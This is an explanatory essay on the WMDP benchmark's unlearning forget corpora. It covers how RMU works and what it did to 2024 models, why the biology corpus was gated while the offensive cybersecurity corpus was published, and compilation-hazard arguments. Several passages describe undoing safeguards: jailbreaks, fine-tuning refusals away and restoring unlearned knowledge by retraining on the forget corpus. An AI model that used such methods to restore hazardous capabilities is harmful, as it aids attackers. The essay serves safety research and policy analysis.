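# Released Unlearning Forget Corpora as Dual-Use Resources

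## What a forget corpus is and how unlearning uses it

A forget corpus is a collection of text that represents knowledge someone wants to remove from a language model. Researchers use it with a machine unlearning method, which changes a trained model so that it loses that knowledge without being retrained from scratch. They also use a retain corpus, which represents what the model should keep. In AI safety, the knowledge to remove is hazardous, such as knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A forget corpus for safety work therefore contains text about a dangerous subject, and anyone with a copy can also use it for ordinary training.

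The best-known examples are the biology corpus and the cybersecurity corpus from WMDP, a 2024 benchmark. WMDP published the cybersecurity text but restricted access to the biology text.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. To train the model, a program runs a passage through it, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

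Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text comes from across the internet, so it includes virology papers and hacking tutorials unless someone removes them. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. It needs far less computing because the model has already learned language and general knowledge.

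Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds the weights. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can reverse the release.

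This matters because most safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. The main safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model to decline harmful requests. Users get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid a refusal. A company can add filters on its servers to screen questions and answers, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters out and fine-tune the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection can at most make them laborious to remove.

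If a model lacks hazardous knowledge, a successful jailbreak can't extract it. Developers can filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Unlearning instead tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, explains that this is useful in practice because hazardous knowledge often enters through web-scale training or somebody else's fine-tuning, where a developer has little control over the data. *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution" because unlearning may only suppress the knowledge, so that the parameters still store it but the answers no longer show it.

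### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public test for comparing unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test uses proxy questions because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build weapons. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that a reviewer flagged as sensitive.

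The published version, as Li and colleagues give it in the conference proceedings, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (Older figures still circulate. The original announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions and describes an earlier unlearning method called CUT.)

The model receives a question with four options lettered A to D, and no worked examples. A program then checks which of the four letters the model favours most as the next token and records that letter as the answer. Guessing earns 25%. A model cannot avoid being scored by refusing, because the program compares only those four letters. The test also does not require the model to explain or carry out anything, so Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that a malicious user would need,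 but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous.

### Why unlearning works from a corpus and not from the questions

Unlearning first drew attention as a way to comply with privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the forget set is exactly those records, a known part of the model's training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers now use the term "unlearning", keeps to that meaning and says a model has unlearned data only if it is at least approximately equivalent to one retrained without it. Under this definition, a method that deliberately keeps an ability gained from the deleted data may be very useful, but it should be called suppression or editing.

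*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) explains that in safety research, the forget and retain sets are curated data that stand for capabilities, and they need not match any part of the model's actual training data. This is why forget corpora exist as separate datasets. Someone has to decide which text best represents the hazard and assemble it, whereas in a privacy case the company already has the records.

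Li and colleagues used the WMDP questions only to test models, and unlearned from separate text. They chose not to unlearn from the questions themselves because they wanted methods that generalise, so that a limited sample of text would be enough to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge. A model that had unlearned from the questions might have lost only the ability to answer those 3,668 items, and a low score would then be weak evidence about what else it could do. For biology, the separate text came from research papers that the question writers had drawn on, and for cybersecurity, it came from the code-sharing site GitHub.

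That choice keeps the test valid, but it also makes the training text more sensitive than the test questions. A multiple-choice question reveals a fact or two, whereas text meant to represent a field has to explain it at length.

### RMU step by step

The revised paper uses an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU interferes with the internal signals the model would use to form an answer, rather than training the model to give wrong answers.

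A passage goes through the network's layers in sequence. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes what the model has computed about that token so far. RMU works on the activations at one fairly early layer.

1. Keep two copies of the model. One stays frozen for reference, and training changes the other.
2. Draw a random direction once and hold it fixed.
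3. Run a passage from the forget corpus through the changing copy, and measure how far its activations lie from a distant point in that random direction.
4. Run a passage from the retain corpus through both copies, and measure how far the changing copy has drifted from the frozen one.
5. Adjust the weights so that a weighted sum of the two distances falls. Then take new passages and repeat.

The distance in step 3 is the forget loss:

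$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget corpus, $x_f$ is a passage drawn from it, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the token's activation at the chosen layer in the copy of the model being trained. $\mathbf{u}$ is the random unit vector, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies. $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages.

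The distance in step 4 is the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain corpus, $x_r$ a passage from it with $L_r$ tokens, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ the activation of the same token in the untouched copy. The full loss is

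$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets how heavily damage to ordinary text counts.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 5$, the target is $(3, 4)$. Suppose a forget passage has two tokens, whose activations start at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Their squared distances from the target are $4 + 16 = 20$ and $9 + 4 = 13$, so the forget loss is the average, 16.5. The retain loss is zero because the two copies are still identical.

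Suppose training has moved the forget activations to $(2.5, 3.5)$ and $(3, 3)$. The squared distances are 0.5 and 1, so the forget loss is 0.75. Suppose also that a retain passage's activations have drifted from $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ in the frozen copy to $(1.1, 1)$ and $(2, 0.2)$. The squared distances are 0.01 and 0.04, so the retain loss is 0.025. With $\alpha = 100$, the full loss is $0.75 + 2.5 = 3.25$, down from 16.5 before training. A cruder change might move the forget activations exactly to the target but shift each retain activation by 0.5 in one entry. The forget loss would then be 0 and the retain loss 0.25, for a full loss of 25. This is higher than the loss before training because $\alpha$ weights the retain loss so heavily, which is how it steers training away from such changes.

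The example also shows why the model loses track of the text. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the forget loss into the distance of the average activation from the target and the spread of the activations around their average. In the example, the spread falls from 1.25 to 0.125. The two tokens' activations start at right angles and end up very close together, so the later layers have little information left to tell them apart.

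The activations also grow much longer, and Li and colleagues think this accounts for most of the method's effect. The older method, CUT, pushed activations in the direction of a novice's understanding of the subject. When Li and colleagues analyzed its components, they found that the increase in length mattered but the direction hardly did, so they replaced the meaningful direction with a random one. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) proposes that scrambled activations lead to bad answers because the randomness carries through to the scores of the candidate next tokens, leaving the model with low confidence in all of them and making its output wrong or nonsensical.

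In practice, RMU changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, it alternates between the two forget corpora. The authors did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### What RMU did to the models of 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to several open-weight models, including Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which have about 7 billion and 34 billion weights. They checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would average 25.

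| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
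| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

This was a strong result for its time. Of the three earlier methods tested on Zephyr-7B, the most effective on biology lowered the score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by almost seven points.

In the virology row, both models score at about chance level on introductory questions after unlearning. This loss barely affects the overall MMLU score, which is an average over 57 subjects. The researchers attribute the loss partly to their retain corpus, a set of Wikipedia articles called Wikitext, which gives RMU no way to learn the difference between hazardous and textbook virology. They had collected a biology retain corpus for that purpose, but set it aside because RMU performed better when the retain text differed in kind from the forget text. When the two were closely related, training on the retain text tended to restore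 the knowledge that RMU was removing.

A cleaner experiment suggests that the problem lies in RMU as well as in the choice of text. Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on facts about 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university subject, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them and keep the subjects. RMU removed the occupations but also lowered accuracy on the subjects from 99% to 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, and tuning the method did not prevent the loss. Their own method, which only weakens the statistical link between an activation and the token that follows it, kept accuracy on the subjects at 97%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU by 0.2 points. That is impressive, although the 0.2 is again an average over all MMLU subjects.

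It was unclear from the start whether RMU had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. Two of the 2024 checks suggested removal. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps and got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though Li and colleagues ran it on just one question from each subject. They also suspected that a method which alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

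They could tolerate that suspicion because they were protecting closed models, where the provider applies unlearning just before deployment and users never have access to the weights. They conceded that malicious actors could trivially restore the knowledge in open-weight models, and that their work would leave this risk unaddressed if open models caught up with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are now less than a year ahead.

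Researchers still use RMU and its data. Shkabrii and colleagues describe RMU as "one of the most widely used unlearning methods". *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which reports better scores than RMU on Yi-34B, uses the WMDP corpora as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set. New methods need a forget corpus to train on, and researchers need to use the same corpus across methods to compare them.

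### The same text in both directions

Ordinary training on a passage $x$ of $n$ tokens lowers its prediction error,

$$J(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Each training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which the error rises fastest:

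$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

with $\eta$ as the size of the step. Repeated over a body of text, this is how a model learns what the text contains. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, changes the minus sign to a plus. The program reads the same passages and computes the same gradient, and the model gets worse at predicting them. It is a blunt tool: in the tests of *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* it brought WMDP scores close to chance but took a good deal of general knowledge with them. RMU is gentler and uses a different loss, but its raw material is still the passages themselves.

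In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppress medical knowledge with gradient ascent during pretraining. They then fine-tune the model on medical papers with gradient descent, as an attacker would, to measure how much training it takes to teach the subject. Li and colleagues had already done something similar using the same file for both steps. After unlearning cybersecurity from a model, they fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on the cybersecurity forget corpus, and its WMDP score recovered. The file could serve both purposes unchanged because a forget corpus is only text, and the training program sets the direction of training.

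## What was published with WMDP and what was restricted

Besides the open cybersecurity forget corpus and the restricted biology one, Li and colleagues released retain corpora for both subjects and some harmless text for practising unlearning. Most of the sizes below come from the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The size of the biology retain corpus comes from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project on pretraining data filtering that used the WMDP papers.

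| Corpus | Source of the text | Size | Access in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology forget corpus | PubMed papers | about 24,500 rows | on request |
| Cybersecurity forget corpus | GitHub passages | about 1,000 rows | open |
| Biology retain corpus | PubMed papers | about 60,000 papers | open |
| Cybersecurity retain corpus | GitHub passages | not listed separately | open |
| Economics, law and physics corpora | openly licensed textbooks | about 8,900 rows | open |

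### The biology corpus

The papers in the biology forget corpus come from PubMed, the US government's public database of biomedical literature. Li and colleagues say almost nothing about them beyond their link to WMDP's biology questions. Those questions range from the history of biological weapons to the viral vectors that doctors use in gene therapy, so the papers presumably do too.

If each row is one paper, the corpus holds about 19 papers for every published biology question. The WMDP paper doesn't explain this ratio. The question writers may have read widely, or the team may have added other papers on the same topics. Later descriptions don't make clear which happened. EleutherAI counts about 20,000 papers, and *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes the corpus only as PubMed papers related to biological threats. The difference matters because papers that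 experts chose one at a time would reflect more of the experts' judgement than papers found by a topic search.

It is also hard to say how hazardous the average paper in the corpus is. In April 2024 Li and colleagues dropped some biology questions because the knowledge had too little potential for misuse. They had also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They do not record whether the papers behind either group of questions stayed in the corpus, so it could include both papers of little concern and papers behind the withheld questions.

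The team selected papers for their connection to the questions and describes no step in which anyone rated the papers' usefulness to an attacker. The team also points out that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers, which models had probably already seen in pretraining.

### The cybersecurity corpus

For cybersecurity, the team did select for usefulness. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "red team" (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) and "fuzzing tutorial" (fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input to find its flaws). They had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept only those that scored 9 or higher.

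Li and colleagues instructed Mixtral to score each passage from 0, for no technical content about offensive cybersecurity, to 10, for very detailed technical content. To count as relevant, a passage had to contain procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an offensive operation. Text that only discussed the subject did not qualify, and the instructions specifically excluded textbooks and other resources that lacked enough detail to act on. Li and colleagues do not describe any human check of the ratings, so some passages may fall short of this standard, but they were clearly trying to collect text that would help a reader carry out such operations.

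The resulting corpus is small. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an unlearning method that needs no retain corpus, gives a typical passage length of about 8,000 tokens, which would make the whole corpus roughly 8 million tokens.

A passage can be useful to an attacker without answering any of WMDP's questions. Hu and colleagues tested the overlap between the questions and the forget corpora by searching each subject's corpus for the longer words in each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge. In the other four, the same word appeared in an unrelated context. They estimate that the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions could be learned from the corpus.

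Five matches is a very small sample, and one fifth of 46.1% is closer to 9%. The low figure is still plausible, because the team searched GitHub by topic, not by individual question. The 92.9% for biology is probably too high, since Hu and colleagues did not read a sample of those matches, and 24,500 papers will contain most of the subject's long words anyway. But the biology corpus was developed from the questions' own sources, so it should fit the test more closely. If so, the restricted corpus is better preparation for the WMDP test, while the published one has more text that a person could follow as instructions.

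### Chemistry and the harmless corpora

WMDP has chemistry questions but no publicly released chemistry corpus, so *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* does not test chemistry. The WMDP team did not unlearn chemistry because doing so might have harmed general abilities, so the missing corpus is not evidence that they considered chemistry text too dangerous to publish.

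The WMDP researchers published both retain corpora, hoping later methods would make better use of them, although their own final method used Wikipedia text instead. For the biology corpus, they sampled papers from across the field, left out every paper in the forget corpus, and used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the benchmark questions. For the cybersecurity corpus, they searched GitHub for ordinary computing terms such as "databases" and "web development".

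Researchers can practise unlearning on the harmless corpora, which cover economics, law and physics. The team took Creative Commons textbooks, from high-school to graduate level, and divided them into chunks about a paragraph long. They removed most of the equations and exercises, along with citations and links. A researcher can, for example, use the text to make a model forget economics, then check the result with the economics questions in MMLU.

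Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr-7B unlearn economics, law and physics. Accuracy fell from 60.2% to 27.3% on economics and from 56.7% to 27.8% on law, both close to chance. Physics fell less, from 38.8% to 27.0%, because the model had known little physics before unlearning. Unlearning law also cut the score on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. RMU had similarly damaged knowledge of introductory virology when the target was hazardous biology. Researchers can therefore use harmless text to study at least this unintended loss of related knowledge.

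### How access to the biology corpus changed

The project's README, the introductory page for its code on GitHub, originally had download links for every corpus except the biology forget corpus, for which Li and colleagues provided a request form. This was still the case in October 2024, so anyone who wanted to run the published RMU code on biology first had to get the file through the form.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped write the WMDP paper, ran the application form. Applicants gave their name, email address and institutional affiliations, and listed every collaborator who might access the corpus. Academic researchers also had to name their principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for their work. By applying, people agreed not to share the corpus with anyone but their listed collaborators without explicit permission. This is gated access,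 meaning release only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or receive approval.

Applicants for the corpus were probably screened only lightly. Those with no affiliation could enter "N/A", and the first page of the form had no question about how they planned to use the corpus. SecureBio asked people to email if the dataset had not arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time for background checks. The form lists no criteria for approval, and it is unclear whether anyone was turned down. The process did at least produce a record of who had requested the corpus and a promise from each of them not to share it.

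Li and colleagues later replaced the form in the README with links to a Hugging Face repository for each forget corpus. The Center for AI Safety lists both repositories as last updated on 29 May 2025, so the switch may have happened around then.

The biology corpus may still be restricted, however. The owner of a Hugging Face dataset can let anyone download it, or can require users to log in and accept terms or wait for approval. Neither the README nor the collection page specifies which applies to the biology corpus, so it is unclear whether the team ended the restriction or only moved it to another website.

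Later papers don't resolve the question either. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (October 2026) uses 900 documents from the official biology forget corpus, so researchers can still get it, but they could also get it when access required a form. In May 2026, Hu and colleagues called WMDP's forget text "release-controlled", but they applied the term to both the biology and cybersecurity text, and the cybersecurity text had been open since 2024.

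### The missing explanation

Li and colleagues do not mention the restriction where they describe the corpora, and their introduction promises a public release of datasets, code and models. In the launch announcement, they explain how they kept the questions safe but do not discuss the safety of the corpora. A brief search of the project's GitHub issues and their public posts turned up no explanation either, although one may exist. The explanation below is a reconstruction from what they wrote about other parts of the project.

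The closest thing to a stated reason for restricting the corpus is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, which introduced WMDP and CUT, the predecessor of RMU. CUT works on whole topics and does not need the specific hazardous information it is meant to remove. According to the newsletter, gathering that information "would pose risks in itself" because someone could leak or steal it. The newsletter is describing information the team chose not to gather. The same risks would be a natural reason to restrict a corpus, but taken literally, the passage implies that the forget corpus is less dangerous than that information.

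Security seems a more likely reason for the restriction than copyright, although researchers often can't republish journal articles. The biology retain corpus also consists of PubMed papers, and the team released about 60,000 of those without requiring a form. They also had a biosecurity organisation handle requests for the restricted material.

The paper gives grounds for treating biology more cautiously than cybersecurity. When experts reviewed the questions for sensitive information, most of their concerns were about biology and chemistry, so the team had two more experts check every question in those subjects. The authors also see a difference in the scale of possible harm. They warn that the spread of biological weapons could lead to a catastrophic pandemic and perhaps the collapse of civilisation. They think cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could be catastrophic too, but discuss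 them mainly as a cause of economic and political instability that makes war between great powers more likely.

Another difference is how much the knowledge helps defenders. Li and colleagues believe that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, whereas some areas of biology are primarily offensive. They think a model could lose its knowledge of the history of biological weapons programmes, for example, without becoming much worse at helping to develop countermeasures. Publishing descriptions of cyberattacks has some protective value because security teams can use them to test their own systems.

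### Why the difference in treatment is hard to justify from the text alone

If the concern is that a forget corpus puts usable instructions in one place, the published cybersecurity corpus is more concerning than the restricted one, because the team filtered it for such instructions. Most journal articles report findings to other specialists, and a reader would need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to act on them, whereas someone following a hacking guide may need little more than a computer.

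Both the biology and cybersecurity corpora consist of text that was already online, so prior publication doesn't justify treating them differently. The best defence of the team's decision to restrict only the biology corpus is that misusing it could do more harm. Open cybersecurity text helps defenders, and its worst effects are probably smaller, whereas even a slight increase in the chance of a pandemic might be too much to accept. This is reasonable, but it only establishes how bad misuse of the biology corpus could be, not whether the corpus would make misuse more likely.

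EleutherAI takes a more relaxed view and concludes that it can be relatively open about its own data and results. It describes the knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions as "not unsafe in itself" because it is only a proxy for truly dual-use knowledge. This is a good argument for publishing the questions but a weaker one for publishing the papers, because the paper behind a harmless question can contain much more than the one fact the question writer took from it, and some of that may be sensitive.

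### The case for restriction in five premises

A full argument for restricting a forget corpus has to cover why the corpus would increase the danger and why a restriction would help. The version below is again a reconstruction, and it depends on all five of its premises.

1. The collection adds something to its parts. Every paper in the biology corpus was already available elsewhere, so the argument depends on a compilation hazard, a danger that comes from gathering and selecting items that are each already public. In this case the likeliest source of danger is the experts' work. Developing the WMDP questions cost more than $200,000, and part of what that money paid for was the judgement of specialists about which knowledge matters. Someone with the corpus gets some of that judgement for free. How much they get depends on whether the experts really chose all 24,500 papers.

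2. Training on the collection changes what a model can do. No attacker is likely to read 24,500 papers, but a program can fine-tune an open-weight model on them. In the only such test in the WMDP paper, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity corpus restored an unlearned model's score. Yet if Hu and colleagues are right that the corpus covers only about a tenth of the questions, the text can't have taught the model most of what it regained. Much of that knowledge was probably still in the model, and fine-tuning made it available again. The result is therefore poor evidence about a model that never had the knowledge.

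3. The change amounts to hazardous competence. A model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, and a common objection to the test is that the real obstacles are practical ones, such as obtaining equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these obstacles smaller, and that some kinds of knowledge help people to get past them. This is a good reason to care about knowledge. To support a restriction, though, someone would still have to show that fine-tuning on the corpus gives a model knowledge of that kind, in a form that people can use.

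4. Attackers lack equally good substitutes. What matters here is marginal uplift, meaning what a resource adds to an attacker's ability beyond what the attacker could do without it. PubMed is open to everyone, and Li and colleagues concede that some of the biology knowledge they test is easy for a low-skilled person to find online. Researchers have also used language models to write forget sets, as in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. If an attacker could assemble something almost as good in a few days, withholding the original would achieve very little.

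5. Restriction prevents enough harm to justify its cost. When the possible harm is a pandemic, even a tiny reduction in its probability could be worth a good deal of inconvenience. But the restriction has to produce that reduction, and a form does not stop an applicant who lies or a recipient who shares the file. The costs fall on researchers, who may have to wait for the data or may be unable to reproduce other people's results. With a short form and delivery expected within a day, the original system cost most of them very little, so it would not have had to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. Stricter checks might stop more attackers, but they would also exclude more of the people who are trying to make unlearning work. Some of those people could use the economics, law and physics corpora instead. Anyone who needs to know whether a method removes dangerous biology would still need text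 about dangerous biology.

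## Whether a collection of published papers is more hazardous than the papers

The case for restricting the biology corpus rests on the premise that the collection is more hazardous than the papers in it. Li and colleagues accepted a version of this when they wrote the WMDP questions. They avoided the most sensitive information because a dataset of it "would increase the attack capabilities of malicious actors", and they cited two biosecurity papers in support. They also thought some areas of dual-use biology were too sensitive even to list in a public benchmark. They did not say whether the same reasoning applies to a file of published papers.

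### What gathering adds

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by how the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. Attackers have to search through countless ways of doing harm, and anyone who singles out the most potent does part of that search for them. Bostrom's other three types concern role models, what a message reveals about its sender, and vivid wording, and have little to do with a dataset of journal articles. Bostrom catalogues these hazards but does not try to estimate how common or serious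 any of them is.

A compilation hazard is the danger of gathering items that are already public. It is mostly what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because the collection draws attention to the items, but it also saves people some of the work of finding them.

The hazard of a collection differs from the hazard of new information, because copying 24,500 published papers into a file adds no new facts, unlike publishing the result of an experiment. Compiling also differs from drawing an inference across sources. If one paper reports that a drug thins the blood and another reports that a certain disease thickens it, someone who reads both may guess that the drug would help, although that guess appears in neither paper. Putting the two papers in one folder makes the guess more likely, but the reader still has to make it.

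Compiling papers does not make them easier to understand. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions specialist jargon as one thing that can make misuse harder, and a corpus leaves the jargon in place. Rewriting the papers as a plain-language course would create a different and probably larger hazard.

These hazards often occur together. The main example in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) is a team that assembled a virus from synthetic DNA and published its methods. Specialists already knew this was possible because other teams had assembled much larger genomes. Most people would not have connected the work to dangerous viruses, but news articles then pointed out the connection.

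Esvelt, who later co-wrote the WMDP paper, also proposed having companies that make DNA to order check each order against a database of hazardous sequences. He complains that the genomes of viruses that might kill millions are already online, yet he wants the database kept private, ideally even from the experts who build it, so that each knows only their own entries. That precaution makes most sense if a list of the worst sequences is more dangerous than the same sequences scattered among all the others.

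### How the US government treats collections of unclassified items

Officials who handle state secrets have argued about this problem for decades. Under the present US rule, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), they may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal by themselves. The relationship must also meet the ordinary standards for classification, which require an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Officials may not classify a collection just because it is large or convenient.

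The order still governs classification, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system. The US Department of Defense also teaches the principle to its staff in *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, which warns that unclassified data may become classified when aggregated.

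The order would not cover the WMDP corpus, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. But its condition is still a useful test. The biology corpus reveals that biosecurity specialists connected these papers with questions about hazardous knowledge. A paper can't reveal that about itself, so the corpus does add an association. It is much less clear whether disclosing that association would do damage that anyone could describe, and the answer depends on how carefully the specialists chose the papers.

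*Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared in 1992 in a periodical for US classification managers, treats expert selection as the deciding factor in whether a compilation should be classified. According to the article, a list of every report an agency produced in a year should stay unclassified, because a clerk could compile it and so could an adversary. If disclosing each item would do no damage, disclosing all of them would do none either. A technical handbook is different because a specialist had to decide which values were reliable. That judgement is new information, and officials can ask whether it needs protection.

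The sum-of-zeros argument works only if "unclassified" means harmless. According to a footnote in the article itself, officials may instead release an item because its benefits outweigh a small risk. The risks of many such items can add up while their benefits overlap. Biology papers are surely like these items, since nobody checked that each one posed zero risk before publication.

Still, a rule based on quantity alone is hard to apply. In the article's hypothetical case, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and it is unclear how to classify a list of 23, or 499. The article also rejects an exception for collections that took enormous effort to assemble, unless the work required knowledge of the subject.

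In a 1978 court case discussed in the article, the National Security Council had refused to release a list of the unclassified titles of its policy memoranda. The titles were in chronological order, and the government argued that a foreign analyst could learn from them which issues worried the White House and when. The court accepted this, but left the requester free to ask for an edited list with the titles in scrambled order. The court seems to have worried more about the order of the titles than about the titles themselves.

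### Text, labour and judgement

A corpus can give its user the text, save them the work of gathering and cleaning it, and show them which papers experts consider important. Which of these benefits matter depends on whether the user reads the corpus or trains a model on it.

A person gains little from the text, since they could look up the papers one by one, and little from the cleaning, since stray page numbers and broken columns don't stop anyone from reading. The specialists' judgement that these papers are connected with biological weapons could help more, because a newcomer doesn't know where to start, but 24,500 papers are far too many to start with. Reading them all would take about 12 years at an hour per paper, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. The corpus doesn't identify which ten to read, so a reading list of ten from the same specialists would help a newcomer far more.

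Training requires the text, and a ready-made collection saves the work of downloading the papers, extracting the words from files designed for printing, and removing duplicates and debris. The experts' judgement affects training only through which papers they included. Each token counts equally, whether it comes from a paper an expert considered crucial or one that was included because of a loose search. Good selection therefore raises the share of relevant text and reduces the computing needed.

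So a long, unranked corpus suits a program better than a person. This complicates the first premise, because the judgement in the corpus is the hardest part to replace but the part a program uses least directly.

### Four altered corpora

Suppose first that the WMDP team had published only the papers' PubMed reference numbers, with no text. The list would still reflect the team's judgement about which papers to include. A human reader would lose almost nothing, because they could look up any paper that interested them. Someone planning a training run would have to collect and clean the text themselves, and might fail to get papers behind paywalls, but for the other papers this work would be tedious rather than difficult.

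Esvelt would probably object to such a list. In one paragraph of the 2018 article, Esvelt complains that dangerous genetic information is easy to find online, then points out that the paragraph deliberately has no citations. Each link to a public hazard seems nearly harmless, but enough of them let anyone find the dangerous details. A list of identifiers is made up entirely of such links. Releasing one instead of the corpus would therefore be an odd compromise if the main worry were expert judgement, but a more sensible one if it were ready-made training data.

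Suppose instead that the text is kept, but the 24,500 papers are shuffled into a million others from general biology and every label is removed. If one corpus paper in a hundred is important, there are 245 important papers. Someone picking papers at random would find one of them about every 100 papers in the original corpus, but only about every 4,200 in the mixture. As with the scrambled titles, every item is still there but the experts' selection is lost.

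A topic search would undo part of the shuffling, because a paper on a dangerous subject still has that subject in its title, but it would not recover the distinctions that experts had drawn between papers on the same subject. Shuffling therefore protects the experts' judgement fairly well. It hardly protects the text, because a model trained on the whole mixture would still process every hazardous paper. That training would take about 42 times as much computing as training on the corpus, and most of the computing would go to ordinary biology.

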